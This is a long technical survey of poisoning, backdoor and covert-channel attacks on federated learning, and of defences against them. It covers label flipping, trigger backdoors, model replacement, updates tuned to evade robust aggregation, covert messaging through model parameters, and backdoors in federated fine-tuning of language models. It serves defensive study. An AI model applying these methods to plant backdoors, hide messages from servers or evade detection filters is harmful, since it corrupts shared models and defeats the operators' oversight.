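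This attacker needs only to run the model and change its own data, not inspect the model's parameters, so even an adversary limited to data poisoning could get feedback if its software let it query the current model. However, Costa and colleagues assume that the server sends each new model to every participant, selected or not. If the server sends it only to selected participants, an attacker gets no feedback in rounds when it isn't selected. The attacker also can't tell from the model alone whether a missing backdoor means that the server rejected its update or that honest updates outweighed it.

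### Passing messages through the global model

Because all participants receive the same model, one can use it to send messages to another. Costa and colleagues designed the first such covert channel, meaning a route for communication through something not intended for it. It transmits one bit at a time:

1. The receiver takes an image of a handwritten 8 and erases it from the left until the model is on the verge of reading it as a 3. A small change to the model is then enough to switch the label.
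2. The sender and receiver agree on a period of several rounds, long enough for the server to select the sender at least once.
3. To send a 1, the sender poisons its training data so that the label switches during the period. To send a 0, it keeps the label the same.
4. The receiver classifies the image at the start and end of the period. It reads a 1 if the label has changed and a 0 if it hasn't.

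They demonstrated a ten-bit message but left the error rate and the chance of detection to later work.

Liang and Wang (2023), in *Covert Communication Based on the Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*, sent far more data by writing to the parameters directly. This requires control of the sender's software. The two colluders choose a set of parameters in advance. The sender pushes each one above zero to encode a 1 or below zero to encode a 0, and trains the rest normally. The receiver averages each chosen parameter over several rounds and reads its sign. In a federation of 20 participants, a 120-bit text had arrived by round 80 and an 11,040-bit picture had arrived by round 200.

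The signal weakens as the federation grows. Suppose n equally weighted participants train in every round, a chosen parameter starts at zero, and the sender always uploads the value r for it. If honest training doesn't change the parameter, its value after k rounds is r · (1 − (1 − 1/n)^k). After 40 rounds, that is 87% of r with 20 participants and 55% with 50. Honest training will usually counteract this change, and a sender that takes part in only one or two rounds has almost no effect. *FedComm* (2022) spreads each message over many parameters. It delivered kilobit messages among 100 participants, but delivery also slowed as the number of participants rose. *FL-Talk* hides the message in the frequency spectrum of the parameters.

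Colluders with an ordinary internet connection have little use for sending messages through the model. Liang and Wang consider malware inside a hospital or bank, on an isolated network that only the model leaves. The main danger there is that records leak out, since the messages barely affect the model's accuracy.

Adding noise to the sender's model weakened the signal, but the message still got through at the middle of the three noise levels Liang and Wang tested. They also found that the sender's model was close to the honest ones in length, direction and accuracy. This is weaker evidence of stealth than it seems, because they compared whole models, and all local models in a round look alike because they start from the same w. Comparing updates would remove this common part. Liang and Wang suggest that the server could record every parameter change from every participant, which appears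 to work but takes a lot of resources. The server can't do this under secure aggregation.

### Hiding the model from participants

All these uses depend on access to the model, so one defence is to withhold it. The server can encrypt w so that only a secure enclave on the participant's device can decrypt it. An enclave is a protected part of a processor whose memory even the device's owner can't normally read. If local training also runs inside it, the owner can't tamper with the training code either. Every participant then needs hardware that can run training inside an enclave, and a flaw in that hardware could expose the model. An adversary can still supply poisoned data and, if participants are allowed to use the model, test a backdoor or run the one-bit channel.

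Encryption alone is less practical. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, but *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) counts its heavy computation as a basic obstacle to large-scale use. The paper's scheme needs less computation and hides the global model from the server, but participants can still read the model because they need it for training. Google's newer Gboard system trains on server hardware, so phones don't receive the intermediate models.

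### Tampering with the broadcast

*Federated Learning Attacks and Defenses* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2022) notes that a malicious server can corrupt the model before any participant trains on it. The server can also send different models to different participants. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) describes an attack in which the server sends the normal model to one victim and sends the other participants parameters chosen so that their training produces no change. The sum of the updates then equals the victim's update, so secure aggregation no longer protects it.

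Some large federations place intermediate aggregators, for instance one per region, between the server and the participants to pass the model down and combine updates on the way back. A compromised aggregator can alter the model for every participant below it. An attacker on the network could also alter the model sent over a single connection, and Li and colleagues list such a "middleman" among the threats to federated learning.

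Tampering with one participant's copy of the model makes an honest participant send a harmful update. Suppose a parameter in the global model is already at its best value, 2.0, and an attacker changes it to 3.0 in one participant's copy. Training brings it down to 2.4, so the participant reports a change of −0.6. If there are ten equally weighted participants and the other nine report no change, the server moves the global value from 2.0 to 1.94. If participants upload whole models instead of differences, the server averages nine values of 2.0 with one of 2.4 and gets 2.04. The error has the opposite sign, but in both cases the attacker has moved the global model without controlling any participant.

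Encrypted and authenticated connections stop the network attacker. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues assume that all links use TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. TLS lets a participant check that it is connected to the right machine and detect any change to the data in transit. But it protects data only between machines, so an intermediate aggregator can still alter what it passes on. To prevent this, the server can sign the model together with the round number, so that the aggregator cannot change the model or pass off an old one as new.

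A signature doesn't protect participants if the server is malicious. Participants can detect whether the server sent them different models by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints that almost certainly change if the file changes. They must publish or exchange the hashes somewhere the server doesn't control, or it could show each participant a hash that matches that participant's copy. Matching hashes prove only that everyone received the same model, which the server may have corrupted.

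Liao and colleagues address this case with a check that the server has added up the participants' models correctly:

1. The server sums the participants' models, which they have masked with random numbers, and sends the result back.
2. Each participant hashes the result and uses the hash to generate a list of random numbers, v, with one number per parameter. All participants get the same v if they received the same result.
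3. Each participant multiplies its own model by v, parameter by parameter, adds up the products and shares this single number through the server.
4. The participants remove the masks to obtain the true sum of the models, and apply v to it in the same way. The answer should equal the total of the numbers they shared.

For example, if two participants have the models (1, 2) and (3, 0), the correct sum is (4, 2). If v = (2, −1), the models' dot products with v are 0 and 6, which add up to 6. The sum's dot product with v is also 6. If v stayed the same and the server returned (5, 2), the participants would get 8 instead of 6 and detect the error. In an earlier scheme, VERSA, the participants share a secret list of numbers, and a server that learns it can forge a result that passes the check. Here v needn't be secret. Any change to the result also changes v, so the server can't choose a forgery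 to fit it.

The check works only if participants don't collude with the server by reporting false numbers. It covers only the server's arithmetic, so a poisoned model that the server adds correctly will pass. Because the check relies on addition, it doesn't work directly for a rule such as the median.

### Federations without a server

In a peer-to-peer federation, every participant acts as its own server. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) describes a round in which each participant trains its current model, sends the result to its neighbours (the participants it is directly connected to), combines its own model with the ones it receives, and starts the next round from this combination. The participants therefore hold many versions of the model, which influence one another, rather than a single global model.

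Uploading and broadcasting are therefore the same step, and a malicious participant's model goes straight to its neighbours. It can send an honest model to a neighbour that checks carefully and a poisoned one to the rest. If each model carries the sender's signature, neighbours can expose this by comparing hashes over a connection that doesn't run through the sender. The comparison doesn't detect a participant that sends the same poisoned model to everyone.

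Participants also see more than they would with a server, because they receive individual models instead of an average. In *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (2022), an adversary uses the models of several neighbours to estimate what they have in common, then subtracts this from a victim's model to isolate the victim's contribution. The attack stops working once the models are nearly identical.

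The effect of a malicious model depends on the network's topology, or who is connected to whom. If participants average models with equal weights, a participant with k neighbours gives each model, including its own, a weight of 1/(k + 1). In a ring of 100 participants, a malicious participant's model has a third of the weight in each of its two neighbours' averages, but its influence takes 50 rounds to reach the far side and weakens on the way. If all 100 are connected to one another, the model has only 1% of the weight in each average but reaches everyone in one round.

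The topology also determines whether robust aggregation has an honest majority at each participant. Ten malicious participants are 1% of a federation of 1,000, but if all ten connect to one participant that has nine honest neighbours, they supply most of the models it receives. Sybils can affect honest participants only through such connections, which Werthenbach and Pouwelse call attack edges.

An adversary can also spread its Sybils out so that no honest participant sees two of them. FoolsGold then has no similar updates to compare, and Werthenbach and Pouwelse found that it gave poor protection in peer-to-peer federations. In their alternative, SybilWall, participants pass information through the network so that each can compare models from beyond its own neighbourhood. Across four datasets and several attacks, all of them data poisoning, SybilWall kept its accuracy more consistently than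 the other defences they tested. As with FoolsGold, adversaries with few Sybils succeeded more often than those with many.

A participant could instead test each model on its own data and give less weight to those with a high average loss. *Defending Against Diverse Attacks in Federated Learning Through Consensus-Based Bi-Level Optimization* (2024) explains how a malicious participant with more data than its neighbours can pass this test. Suppose an honest neighbour's model has a loss of 0.3 on each of ten classes. The malicious participant mislabels one class, which raises its model's loss on that class to 1.2, but its extra data lowers the loss on the other nine to 0.2, so both models average 0.3. Comparing the losses class by class would reveal the attack, but only to a participant that has examples of the mislabelled class, which many may lack if the data are non-IID.

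## Local training: poisoned data and altered objectives

The server has less information about local training than about any other step, because it has access to neither the examples nor the computation. In centralised training, an operator can search the dataset for suspicious records and delete them. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) point out in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* that this kind of filtering doesn't work in federated learning, since the server receives updates and not the records behind them.

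### Flipping labels

Label flipping is the simplest form of data poisoning. The adversary picks a source class and a target class, such as dog and cat, and relabels all its dog images as cats. It leaves the images unchanged and doesn't need to know anything about the model or the aggregation rule.

The effect follows from how a classifier learns. It computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Under the usual training loss (cross-entropy), the gradient with respect to the score of class c is p_c − y_c, where p_c is the model's probability for that class and y_c is 1 if the label is c and 0 otherwise. Training moves the score in the direction opposite to the gradient. If a confident model assigns a 90% probability to "dog" for a picture of a dog, the correct label raises the dog score in proportion to 0.1, while the label "cat" lowers it in proportion to 0.9,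 so the false label changes that score nine times as strongly.

A few false labels may not change the model's answer. If one in ten equally weighted participants flips its labels, the model's confidence in "dog" settles at about 90%, where the pushes of +0.1 from the nine honest participants cancel the one push of −0.9. The model still classifies the picture as a dog. Pictures that look a little like cats are more vulnerable. If honest training would leave one at 60% dog and 40% cat, flipping a fifth of the dog labels lowers the dog probability to 48%, and the answer changes to "cat".

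Tolpegin and colleagues tested label flipping in a federation of 50 participants, five of whom took part in each of 200 rounds. They used CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing. The data were IID, and the malicious share ranged from 2% to 50%. On CIFAR-10, recall for dogs (the share of dog photographs that the model labels as dogs) fell by 3.2 percentage points with 4% malicious participants. It fell by 7.9 points at 10%, 25.4 points at 20% and 49.5 points at 30%. At 40%, the model no longer recognised any dogs.

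Overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4% in that last case, because dogs were a tenth of the test images and the model also recognised more of the cats. In a task with 100 classes, losing one class would barely change overall accuracy, so an operator has to check each class separately to notice it.

The model's existing mistakes were a poor predictor of which label flips would do the most damage. Without an attack, it mistook 200 of the 1,000 test dogs for cats but only 16 of the 1,000 aeroplanes for birds. Yet relabelling training images of aeroplanes as birds usually did slightly more damage than relabelling dogs as cats.

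The attack's effect depended heavily on when malicious participants took part. When they took part only in the first 75 rounds, the final model was about as good as one trained without them. When they took part only after round 75, recall for the source class dropped sharply in rounds with several malicious participants and recovered in rounds with fewer. The final result therefore depended largely on who took part in the last round. When that round included at least one malicious participant, final source-class recall was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than when it included none. An operator could probably avoid much of this loss by testing several late versions of the model class by class and keeping the best.

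Tolpegin and colleagues also varied how often malicious participants were available, by giving each of the five places in a late round a fixed probability of going to one of them. When at least 10% of the federation was malicious, raising this probability from 0.6 to 0.9 increased the damage, and recall losses exceeded 20 points. With smaller shares it made little difference, since 4% of 50 participants is only two, too few to fill most of the five places. These conditions are extreme because even at 0.6, malicious participants take three of the five places on average. The experiment therefore measures the damage when an adversary dominates rounds, not the smaller advantage a phone gains by charging all day.

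Their defence examines the parameters that feed the source class's score, because flipped labels mostly change those. The server extracts these parameters from each update and plots each update as a point in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the updates vary most. Malicious updates formed a separate cluster even when only one of the 50 participants was malicious. If the server doesn't know which class is under attack, it repeats the analysis for every class.

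Honest updates are less alike when data are non-IID, so the clusters may overlap. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo et al., 2025) addresses this by first estimating how much honest updates vary. In the opening rounds, the server groups updates by cosine similarity, treats the dominant group as honest, and records the mean and variance of its similarity scores. It later accepts only updates that fit this distribution. In the paper's tests, this improved accuracy on the attacked class by 43% to 65%. But the method assumes that no adversary takes part in the opening rounds, when one could distort the baseline. An honest hospital that joins later could also have its updates rejected if its patients are unusual.

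### Backdoors in the training data

Label flipping conflicts directly with honest training, because honest participants also have dog images and label them correctly. A backdoor avoids most of this conflict by training the model to give the wrong answer only on inputs that honest participants rarely or never have.

For a trigger backdoor, the attacker adds a fixed pattern, such as a white square in one corner, to some of its training images and changes their labels to the target class. It leaves the rest of its data correct. The local model learns to classify an ordinary image x as usual, but x + Δ as the target, where Δ is the pattern. Accuracy on ordinary images therefore hardly changes. Honest participants have no images with the pattern, so their data doesn't train the model to ignore it. To use the backdoor, the attacker must be able to put the pattern on an input. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu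 and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sticker that makes a self-driving car read a stop sign as a speed limit.

An adversary can create a backdoor without adding a pattern to the inputs, by collecting rare but genuine examples and giving them the wrong label. For a model that reads modern handwriting, Zhang and colleagues describe using digits from historical documents, which have more varied writing styles and more visual noise. Few honest participants have such digits, and the test set contains hardly any, so the errors don't show in the overall accuracy. The backdoor works only on such unusual inputs, and it works best when honest participants have few similar examples, because training on those examples teaches the model the correct labels.

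In a distributed backdoor attack (DBA), the attacker splits the trigger between several participants. If the full trigger is four short bars, each of four malicious participants adds a different bar to its images and labels them as the target class. The global model learns to associate each bar with the target, and the attacker later uses all four together. Each participant alters its images less than it would with the full trigger. The malicious updates should also resemble one another less, which would make them harder for a defence such as FoolsGold to detect. The published attack also scales up the malicious updates, which requires control of the software.

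Since the server's test data won't contain the trigger, some defences also use participants' data. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes two of these, FLShield and CrowdGuard, in which participants evaluate candidate models on their own data and vote on whether each model looks malicious. This tests the models on a wider range of examples, including some rare ones, but helps less against an artificial trigger, which no honest validator has. In one of the paper's tests with handwritten digits, FLShield kept 45% of the malicious updates and 44% of the honest ones, and the attack success rate was still 92%. Honest participants in this test added privacy noise to their updates, which may have made the voting less reliable.

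### Poisoned data from generative models

An adversary can also generate new training examples instead of altering existing ones. If the generated images look plausible under their labels, a check for wrong labels won't find them.

The untargeted attack in *PCDM* uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images in small steps. The adversary trains it on local data with an added shift in the images' features. The images it generates are noisy but recognisable, and keep the labels of the originals. The table shows the global model's accuracy on IID data in experiments with 100 participants, 20 of them in each round. CIFAR-100 is a set of photographs like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes. VagueGAN is an earlier attack based on a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another is trained to tell them from real ones.

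| Attack | CIFAR-10, 5% malicious | CIFAR-10, 30% malicious | CIFAR-100, 5% malicious | CIFAR-100, 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 76.3% | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| Label flipping | 75.7% | 72.9% | 53.0% | 46.7% |
| VagueGAN | 74.9% | 71.9% | 51.5% | 39.4% |
| PCDM | 74.1% | 71.7% | 52.1% | 37.3% |

When 5% of participants were malicious, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about four points. PCDM did clearly more damage than label flipping only on CIFAR-100 and when a large share of participants were malicious, and VagueGAN did as much damage as PCDM or more in several settings. Some of the damage on CIFAR-100 probably comes from poor generated images rather than from deliberate poisoning. Each participant had about 500 photographs, or five per class, and even an unmodified diffusion model trained on so few photographs produced images that lowered accuracy.

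The diffusion model's main advantage is that it generates more varied images than a GAN. GANs tend to produce similar images, so the updates from participants that train on them are more alike than honest updates, and a server can detect this. PCDM's updates varied about as much as honest ones, and the eight detection methods in the comparison largely failed to identify them.

Defences that limit the influence of updates did better. In a second test, with a larger network and 30% malicious participants, PCDM lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 66.0% to 55.3% under federated averaging. Under LASA, a robust aggregation rule that filters each layer of the network separately, accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 61.2%. On CIFAR-10, though, accuracy fell by about six points under LASA, slightly more than under federated averaging.

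Generated data can also serve a targeted attack. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) adapts a conditional GAN, which generates an image for a requested label. The GAN's second network, the discriminator, normally learns to reject images that don't match their labels. The adversary instead trains it to accept real source-class images paired with the target label. The generator then learns to draw the source class when asked for the target class, so it produces mislabelled images automatically.

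The attack was tested on steel defects, power-line faults and surface textures. Its success rate was on average 83.97% higher than that of earlier attacks, and accuracy on the main task fell by less than 8.87%. But by default, eight of the 20 participants (40%) were malicious, and from round 50 onwards they trained only on poisoned data. These conditions are very favourable to the attack, since in a real consortium eight factories would have to collude.

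### Changing the training code

An adversary that controls the software can also change how the participant trains. The easiest settings to change are the number of epochs and the learning rate. Suppose one parameter starts at 0, its best value on the poisoned data is 1, and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance. After k steps the parameter is at 1 − 0.9^k. This is 0.41 after five steps and 0.88 after 20, so training for four times as many steps roughly doubles the update.

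A larger update is easier to notice, so some attacks change the loss function to control how the update looks. In the constrain-and-scale attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, the participant minimises

L = α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_anomaly

L_class measures errors on the training data, including the backdoor examples. L_anomaly measures how unusual the local model would look to the server, for instance by its cosine distance from the global model. With α close to 1, training concentrates on the backdoor, and a lower α makes the update less conspicuous. The adversary doesn't need to know the server's exact test, but L_anomaly helps only if it measures something similar to what that test measures. The second part of the attack, scaling up the finished update, belongs to the upload step.

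The stealthier attack by Bhagoji and colleagues, mentioned under model broadcast, alternates between two objectives instead of adding them. The participant first trains the model to misclassify the chosen inputs, then trains it to regain accuracy on ordinary data while bringing the update closer to an honest one. It repeats these steps until it has met both objectives as well as it can. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attack assumes IID data, presumably because the participant has to estimate an honest update from its own data.

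Projected training targets a server that limits the length, or norm, of each update. Suppose the limit is 2 and local training has produced the update (3, 4), which has length 5. The participant shortens it to (1.2, 1.6), which points the same way and has length 2, and continues training from there. In general, whenever the local model w_i is further than δ from w, the participant replaces it with

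w + δ · (w_i − w) / |w_i − w|

If the server shortened the finished update, it might remove much of the backdoor. The adversary therefore uses projection during training to keep the update within the length limit while looking for the most effective backdoor that fits.

The norm limit δ still restricts the damage. If f of n equally weighted participants are malicious, together they can move the model by at most f·δ/n in one round when η = 1. With three malicious participants among 100 and δ = 2, that is 0.06. The server can reduce this with a smaller δ, but that also shortens more of the honest updates.

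Attested execution is the most direct defence against all these changes. Local training runs inside a secure enclave, as described under model broadcast, and the device also sends signed evidence of which program produced the update, so the server can reject updates from any program but the approved one. The adversary can still choose the data, so how much this defence helps depends on how much weaker data poisoning is than model poisoning.

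### How closely data can imitate an arbitrary update

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that in some settings data poisoning isn't weaker at all. They study personalised federated learning, in which each participant i keeps its own local model θ_i alongside the global model w. Training minimises

Σ L_i(θ_i) + λ · Σ |w − θ_i|²

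The first sum is the local models' error on their own data. The second, weighted by λ, pulls the local and global models together. As λ grows without limit, the models merge and the method becomes ordinary federated learning.

The theorem compares an adversary that can send any vector it likes in each round with one that can only choose a dataset. If the first can bring the global model to a given target, the second can bring it as close to that target as it wants, and the reverse is also true. This holds under four conditions:

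- Each participant's loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck.
- The server's learning rate is constant.
- The vectors that the adversary sends settle down to a fixed vector.
- A participant with enough honest examples almost certainly obtains a local model very close to the one that generated them, whatever the other participants send. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this local PAC* learning and prove it for linear and logistic regression.

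The proof turns the vectors into data in two steps. First, if the vectors converge to g and the global model to the target t, a fixed local model θ = t − g/(2λ) has the same effect on the global model as g did. Second, the adversary uses θ to label many inputs. Under the fourth condition, the prescribed training code recovers θ from these examples.

Suppose nine honest participants have so much data that their local models stay at 0, and the adversary wants to move the global model to 1. The global model settles at the average of the ten local models, so the adversary needs a local model of 10. If the task is to fit y = θx, the adversary can get this by supplying many examples where y is ten times x. Against 999 honest participants, y would need to be 1,000 times x, and even a simple check of the data's range might catch that.

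Farhadkhani and colleagues found the same difficulty more generally. In linear regression, a single poisoned example is enough for the attack, but its values must grow with the number of participants. If the adversary uses inputs of ordinary size instead, the number of poisoned examples it needs grows with the square of the number of participants.

Penalizing the distance |w − θ_i| instead of its square can weaken the attack, because it limits each participant's pull on the global model to at most λ, however extreme its local model is. In a test on handwritten digits with ten honest participants and one adversary, the adversary tried to make the model classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. The attack succeeded with the squared distance but failed with the plain distance.

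The equivalence also means that known limits on robust aggregation apply to data poisoning. If f of N participants are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee that the global model's distance from the honest average will be less than f/(N − f) times the largest distance between two honest participants' preferred models. For one malicious hospital among ten, the factor is 1/9. A malicious hospital can therefore achieve more with data alone when the honest hospitals' preferred models differ more.

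The theorem doesn't contradict Shejwalkar and colleagues' example of a gradient of 7 that no training data can produce, because it concerns where training ends up rather than a single step. The theorem generally doesn't cover deep neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. Swapping two neurons also changes the parameters without changing what the network computes, so no dataset can satisfy the fourth condition, which requires it to single out one set of parameters.

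*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tested how far the idea extends to such networks. The adversary sees the current model and makes new poisoned images at every training step. It first calculates the gradient it would send if it could send anything, such as one pointing opposite to the honest average. It then searches for images whose gradient is as similar as possible to that one. This reverses a known privacy attack, which reconstructs training images from an honest participant's gradient.

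A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than most networks have parameters, so the match is imperfect. The attack was less effective overall than sending the harmful gradient directly, but it could still reduce a network to random guessing with as little as 1% poisoned data. By contrast, the images in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), which were made once before centralised training, were meant to reduce accuracy by far more than their share of the data but did not.

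Much of the adversary's power therefore seems to come from adapting the data to the current model. Attested software could prevent this by blocking changes to the dataset once training begins. This would suit a hospital with a stable archive better than a phone whose owner types new text every day.

### Privacy noise and backdoors

Earlier work also recommended differential privacy as a defence against backdoors, because the noise it adds can drown them out. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one training example. In the version that Li and colleagues study, each participant shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. The parameter ε measures the privacy loss, so a smaller ε means more noise.

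They compared two kinds of adversary. The first controls the training data but can't skip the noise step, because the device enforces it, as attested software would. The second controls all the software and skips the noise. The table shows results for handwritten digits with ε = 1, when six of the 30 participants in each round were malicious and used a white square as the trigger. DeepSight and Flame look for groups of suspicious updates, while Multi-Krum keeps the updates that are closest to one another.

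| Server's filter | Attack success, noise enforced | Attack success, noise skipped | Malicious updates kept, noise enforced | Malicious updates kept, noise skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 99.7% | All | All |
| DeepSight | 83.5% | 13.3% | 100% | 4% |
| Flame | 65.2% | 12.8% | 41% | 2% |
| Multi-Krum | 41.9% | 100.0% | 41% | 98% |

Without a filter, enforced noise weakened the backdoor but left it working on most inputs. The noise also hid malicious updates from two filters, DeepSight and Flame. Both removed almost all malicious updates that had no noise, but couldn't separate malicious updates from honest ones when both had noise. Multi-Krum instead failed when malicious updates had no noise, because those updates were very similar to one another. It kept them and discarded more than half of the honest ones.

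Noise works better against a small number of attackers. With less noise (ε = 5) and no filter, two malicious participants in a round of 30 achieved an attack success rate of 40.9% when the device enforced the noise and 88.9% when they skipped it. With six malicious participants, the rates were 96.6% and almost 100%.

Li and colleagues also designed an attack in which colluding participants imitate the noise that honest participants add while keeping the backdoor. It reached an average attack success rate of 90.3% against six defences. The server can respond by adding noise after aggregation. In their test, noise that lowered the attack success rate from 99.9% to 42.5% also lowered the model's accuracy from 88.2% to 11.2%, little better than guessing among ten digits. Enforcing the noise step on the device would block this attack, but the server's filters would still have trouble finding ordinary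 backdoors in the noise.

### Fine-tuning language models

Participants can also fine-tune a pretrained language model together, each using their own texts. The same kinds of data poisoning apply. A malicious participant can pair a question with a wrong answer, which corresponds to flipping a label. A trigger can be a particular phrase, and a rare natural input can be a topic that few other participants write about.

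Poisoned data is harder to identify in text than in photographs. A photograph of a dog labelled as a cat is plainly wrong, but Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that language processing and content moderation often have no clear ground truth. Activists could supply many texts calling climate change a hoax and insist that these are their honest views. A server that excludes unusual data to stop them may also exclude genuine minority opinions.

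Fine-tuning usually leaves most of the pretrained parameters unchanged, and whether the equivalence theorem applies depends on which parameters are trained. If participants train only a final layer that performs linear or logistic regression, the theorem essentially holds, so an adversary who controls only the data can in principle steer that layer to any target a model poisoner could reach. The adversary would have to find inputs that the frozen layers turn into the exact vectors it needs, perhaps using a generative model.

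Many systems instead train low-rank adapters, which are pairs of small matrices A and B whose product BA the model adds to a large frozen matrix. Doubling B and halving A leaves the product unchanged, so no dataset can determine a single pair, and the loss isn't convex. The theorem therefore doesn't cover adapters, although an adaptive search for poisoned examples, like the one by Bouaziz and colleagues, might still work. Poisoned text is harder to search for than poisoned images because words can't change by tiny amounts.

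Li and colleagues also tested a backdoor on rare inputs in a model that classified tweets as positive or negative. The attack success rate was about 99% even with enforced noise at ε = 1. But the model was a small network that classified only 58% of ordinary tweets correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing, so the result is weak evidence about large language models.

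## Upload: crafted updates, false reports and what the server can check

An honest participant uploads the update its training produced, but a participant that controls its own software can upload any list of numbers of the right length, even if it did no training. The server has no record of the training to check the numbers against, so it can judge them only by their values.

The simplest malicious uploads take no skill. In the Gaussian attack, the participant draws every number at random from a normal distribution centred on 0, and a larger variance does more damage. In the sign-flipping attack, it trains honestly but sends −λ·g_i, its own update reversed and multiplied by a factor λ. Suppose 10 of 50 equally weighted participants do this, and everyone's honest update is the same vector g. The average is then (40 − 10λ)/50 · g. With λ = 1, the model still moves in the right direction,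 but only 60% as far as normal. With λ = 4 it doesn't move, and with a larger λ it moves backwards.

Li and colleagues also describe an attack that replaces a fixed share of the update's entries with zeros. They note that updates like these are far from the honest ones, so robust aggregation rules can find and discard them. More careful attackers either craft a single upload that determines the outcome of the round or make their upload look honest.

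### Model replacement

Suppose an attacker has trained a model X that behaves like w on ordinary inputs but contains a backdoor. If the attacker uploads X − w, averaging dilutes the update. In a round of 100 equally weighted participants with η = 1, it moves the global model only a hundredth of the way to X. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues introduced model replacement in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* to compensate for this dilution before upload.

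With equal weights, the server computes

w_new = w + (η/n) · (g_m + Σ g_i)

where g_m is the malicious update and the sum runs over the n − 1 honest ones. The attacker wants w_new to equal X. Solving for g_m gives

g_m = (n/η)(X − w) − Σ g_i

The attacker doesn't know the last term, but as the model converges, honest updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each participant's data and nearly cancel when added up. The attacker can then ignore their sum and send (n/η)(X − w).

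For example, let n = 10 and η = 1, and let one parameter be 2.0 in w and 2.5 in X. The attacker sends 10 × 0.5 = +5.0. If the nine honest updates add up to +0.1, the new value is 2.0 + 5.1/10 = 2.51, very close to the attacker's target of 2.5. Early in training, the honest updates might all be +0.3 and add up to +2.7. The new value would then be 2.77, and the model may no longer work.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, ten of them in each round, and non-IID data. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a vertically striped wall. Only the attacker had such pictures, between 12 and 30 of each kind, and it held three back for testing. It put 20 of these pictures into every batch of 64 and filled the rest with ordinary ones so that X would stay accurate on everything else.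 The server moved the model by a tenth of the average update per round (η = 0.1 in the formula above), so the attacker multiplied its update by 10/0.1 = 100.

One malicious upload in a single round raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without changing accuracy on ordinary images. Data poisoning without scaling up the upload failed in the same test. In a second experiment, a word predictor trained on the posts of 83,293 Reddit users learned to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Eight malicious participants were enough for an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds, while data poisoning needed at least 50 times as many.

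An attacker who doesn't know n and η can raise the factor from round to round and test each new global model for the backdoor. The factor doesn't have to be exact, since values well below the exact value of 100 also gave high success rates in the word-prediction test.

Scaling makes the attack powerful but also makes the update very long. The loss term for looking normal, described under local training, shortens it a little by keeping X close to w. The server can counter the scaling much more directly by limiting the norm of each update. If X − w has length 1 and the attacker sends 100 times that, a server that caps the length of every update at 2 lets the model move only 0.02 towards X instead of the full distance of 1.

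In the Reddit test, some backdoors needed much longer updates than others. With a scaling factor of 80, the update for "pasta from Astoria is delicious" had a norm of 53.3. The norm was 89.5 with the rare word "palatable" as the ending and 26.7 when the sentence read "tastes delicious". A backdoor needs a shorter update when its sentence has a rare opening and a common final word. With a norm limit of 15, the server would shorten the first update to about 28% of its length, which reduces the effective scaling factor from 80 to about 23.

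*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates model replacement as highly effective but, because it assumes a stronger adversary, less realistic than a backdoor that several participants build up slowly. I think model replacement is realistic mainly where the server can't or doesn't check the norms of updates.

### Updates that stay within the honest spread

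Because honest updates differ from one another, an attacker can craft a malicious update that no test of distance can single out. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) calculates how far such an update can deviate. Its attack shifts every parameter by a number of standard deviations small enough that some honest updates lie further from the mean.

Consider one parameter in a round with n = 50 participants, f = 12 of them malicious, and a server that takes the median. The honest values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. All 12 malicious participants report the same value v, somewhat above μ. If 14 honest participants happen to report something higher, then 26 of the 50 values are at v or above, and v becomes the median. The other 24 honest values, or 63.2% of the 38, must therefore be below v. In a normal distribution, 63.2% of values are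 below μ + 0.34σ, so the attacker can shift the parameter by about 0.34 standard deviations. The general bound, as Zhang and colleagues give it, is

z_max = the largest z with Φ(z) < (n − ⌊n/2 + 1⌋) / (n − f)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z standard deviations.

The formula in the first version of Baruch and colleagues' paper divides by all n participants instead of only the honest ones. For the same case, it gives 36/50 and a shift of 0.58σ. At that shift, only about 11 of the 38 honest participants would be further out, but the attacker needs 14, so 0.34σ is the sounder figure. For the paper's own example of 24 malicious participants among 50, the first formula gives 1.75σ and the corrected one about 1.43σ.

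A shift of a third of a standard deviation can reverse the direction of an update late in training, when the spread of the honest updates is much larger than their mean. If μ is −0.1σ, the average honest update lowers the parameter slightly, but a median of μ + 0.34σ raises it. Krum, which keeps the one update closest to its neighbours, can also select the malicious update, because that update is closer to the mean than honest updates typically are. If all d parameters have the same spread, a typical honest update is σ√d from the mean and the malicious one is only 0.34σ√d from it.

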